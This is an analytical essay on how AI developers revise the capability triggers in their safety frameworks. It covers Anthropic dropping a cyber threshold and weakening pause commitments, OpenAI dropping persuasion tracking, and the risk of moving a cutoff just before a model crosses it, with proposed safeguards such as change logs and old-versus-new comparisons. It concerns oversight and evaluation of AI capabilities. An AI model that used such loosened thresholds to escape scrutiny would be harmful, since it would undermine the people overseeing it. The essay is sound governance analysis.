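Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left the cyber threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic continued to test for the capability. Anthropic released four more versions by July. The changes in April and May clarified the AI-research trigger, strengthened outside review and reworded the trigger for new biological weapons. On 20 July, Anterola and colleagues still listed Anthropic as having no cyber trigger.

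Dropping the category didn't clear any model, because there had been no threshold to cross. But the change came only two months before Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly completed a simulated attack on a company network, when a decision about the threshold would have been most useful. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic admitted its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. That ambiguity is a better reason to rewrite a threshold than to stop trying to write one.

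OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made opposite decisions about a similar danger. In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed its Preparedness Framework to risks that met its new conditions for tracking. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added a trigger for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It said the trigger built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

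Both companies gave reasons, and neither change is obviously wrong. But OpenAI removed the persuasion category because of its view about which risks belong in the framework, not because models had become less persuasive, and the removal did not change the risk.

A developer can also weaken what it commits to do when a model reaches a trigger without changing the trigger itself, so comparing only the triggers would not reveal the change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads version 3.0 as basically giving up on such hard commitments in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

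### Moving the line for a particular model

Developers usually learn that a trigger is badly worded when a model gets close to it. They also have the most to gain from moving the trigger then, so the timing of a revision is weak evidence of why they made it. Anthropic published version 3.0 the same month it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its AI-research trigger had become uncomfortably subjective. The revision could have been a sensible response to a bad trigger or just a convenient change for Anthropic.

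Criteria set in advance make the two easier to tell apart. A developer could state in January that it will raise its cyber cutoff only if outside testers find that hospitals now stop at least half of the attacks that succeeded a year earlier. If it raises the cutoff in June without such a finding, it has to explain why it broke its own rule.

A change log should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, any objections, and the models in testing at the time. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation without these logs. Anthropic publishes dated notes on its revisions, which is better than leaving readers to compare versions themselves.

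The most informative check is to apply the old and new cutoffs to the same models. Suppose a developer raises its cutoff from six networks to eight, arguing that hospitals have better defences.

| Model | Networks it breaks into | Old cutoff of six | New cutoff of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released last year | 3 | Below | Below |
| Released this year | 5 | Below | Below |
| Due for release next month | 7 | Reached | Below |
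| Still in training | 9 | Reached | Reached |

The new cutoff changes the status of only one model, the one the developer is about to release. This doesn't prove bad faith, since there would be little reason to adopt a cutoff that changed no model's status. But the developer's claim that hospitals have better defences can be tested. If it is true, the two older models should also do worse against realistic copies of today's hospital networks than against copies of last year's. If they do just as well, the developer has no basis for the new cutoff.

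Anthropic reworded its biological-weapons trigger only three months before reporting that its models did not meet it. It could usefully publish a similar comparison that shows whether the same models meet the old wording.

A developer can remove most of the suspicion by applying the stricter of the old and new triggers to any model already in testing. OpenAI came close to this by rating Astra under its existing framework while rewriting that framework. The medical licensing committee likewise applied its new score only to people who took the exam on or after 1 July 2025, about two weeks after the announcement.

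### The case for revising

Developers have good reasons to revise their triggers. They wrote the first ones before any model had the capabilities in question, so some were bound to be wrong. Anthropic said its 2025 revision drew on lessons from the previous year, and argued that governance in such a fast-moving field should be "iterative". A developer that could never change its triggers would have to keep bad ones, and would probably write vaguer ones to leave room for interpretation.

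Revisions can also make a trigger stricter, for example by adding a warning sign that appears before AI research is fully automated. A rule against moving triggers would also prevent such improvements.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic changed some requirements "when inconvenient", but still prefers revising them openly to silently breaking a commitment or changing the policy just before a release. That seems right, though openness only lets people see that a requirement has changed. The developer still has to show that the new requirement is better, and it should provide more evidence for a change that lets its next model through than for one that holds it back.
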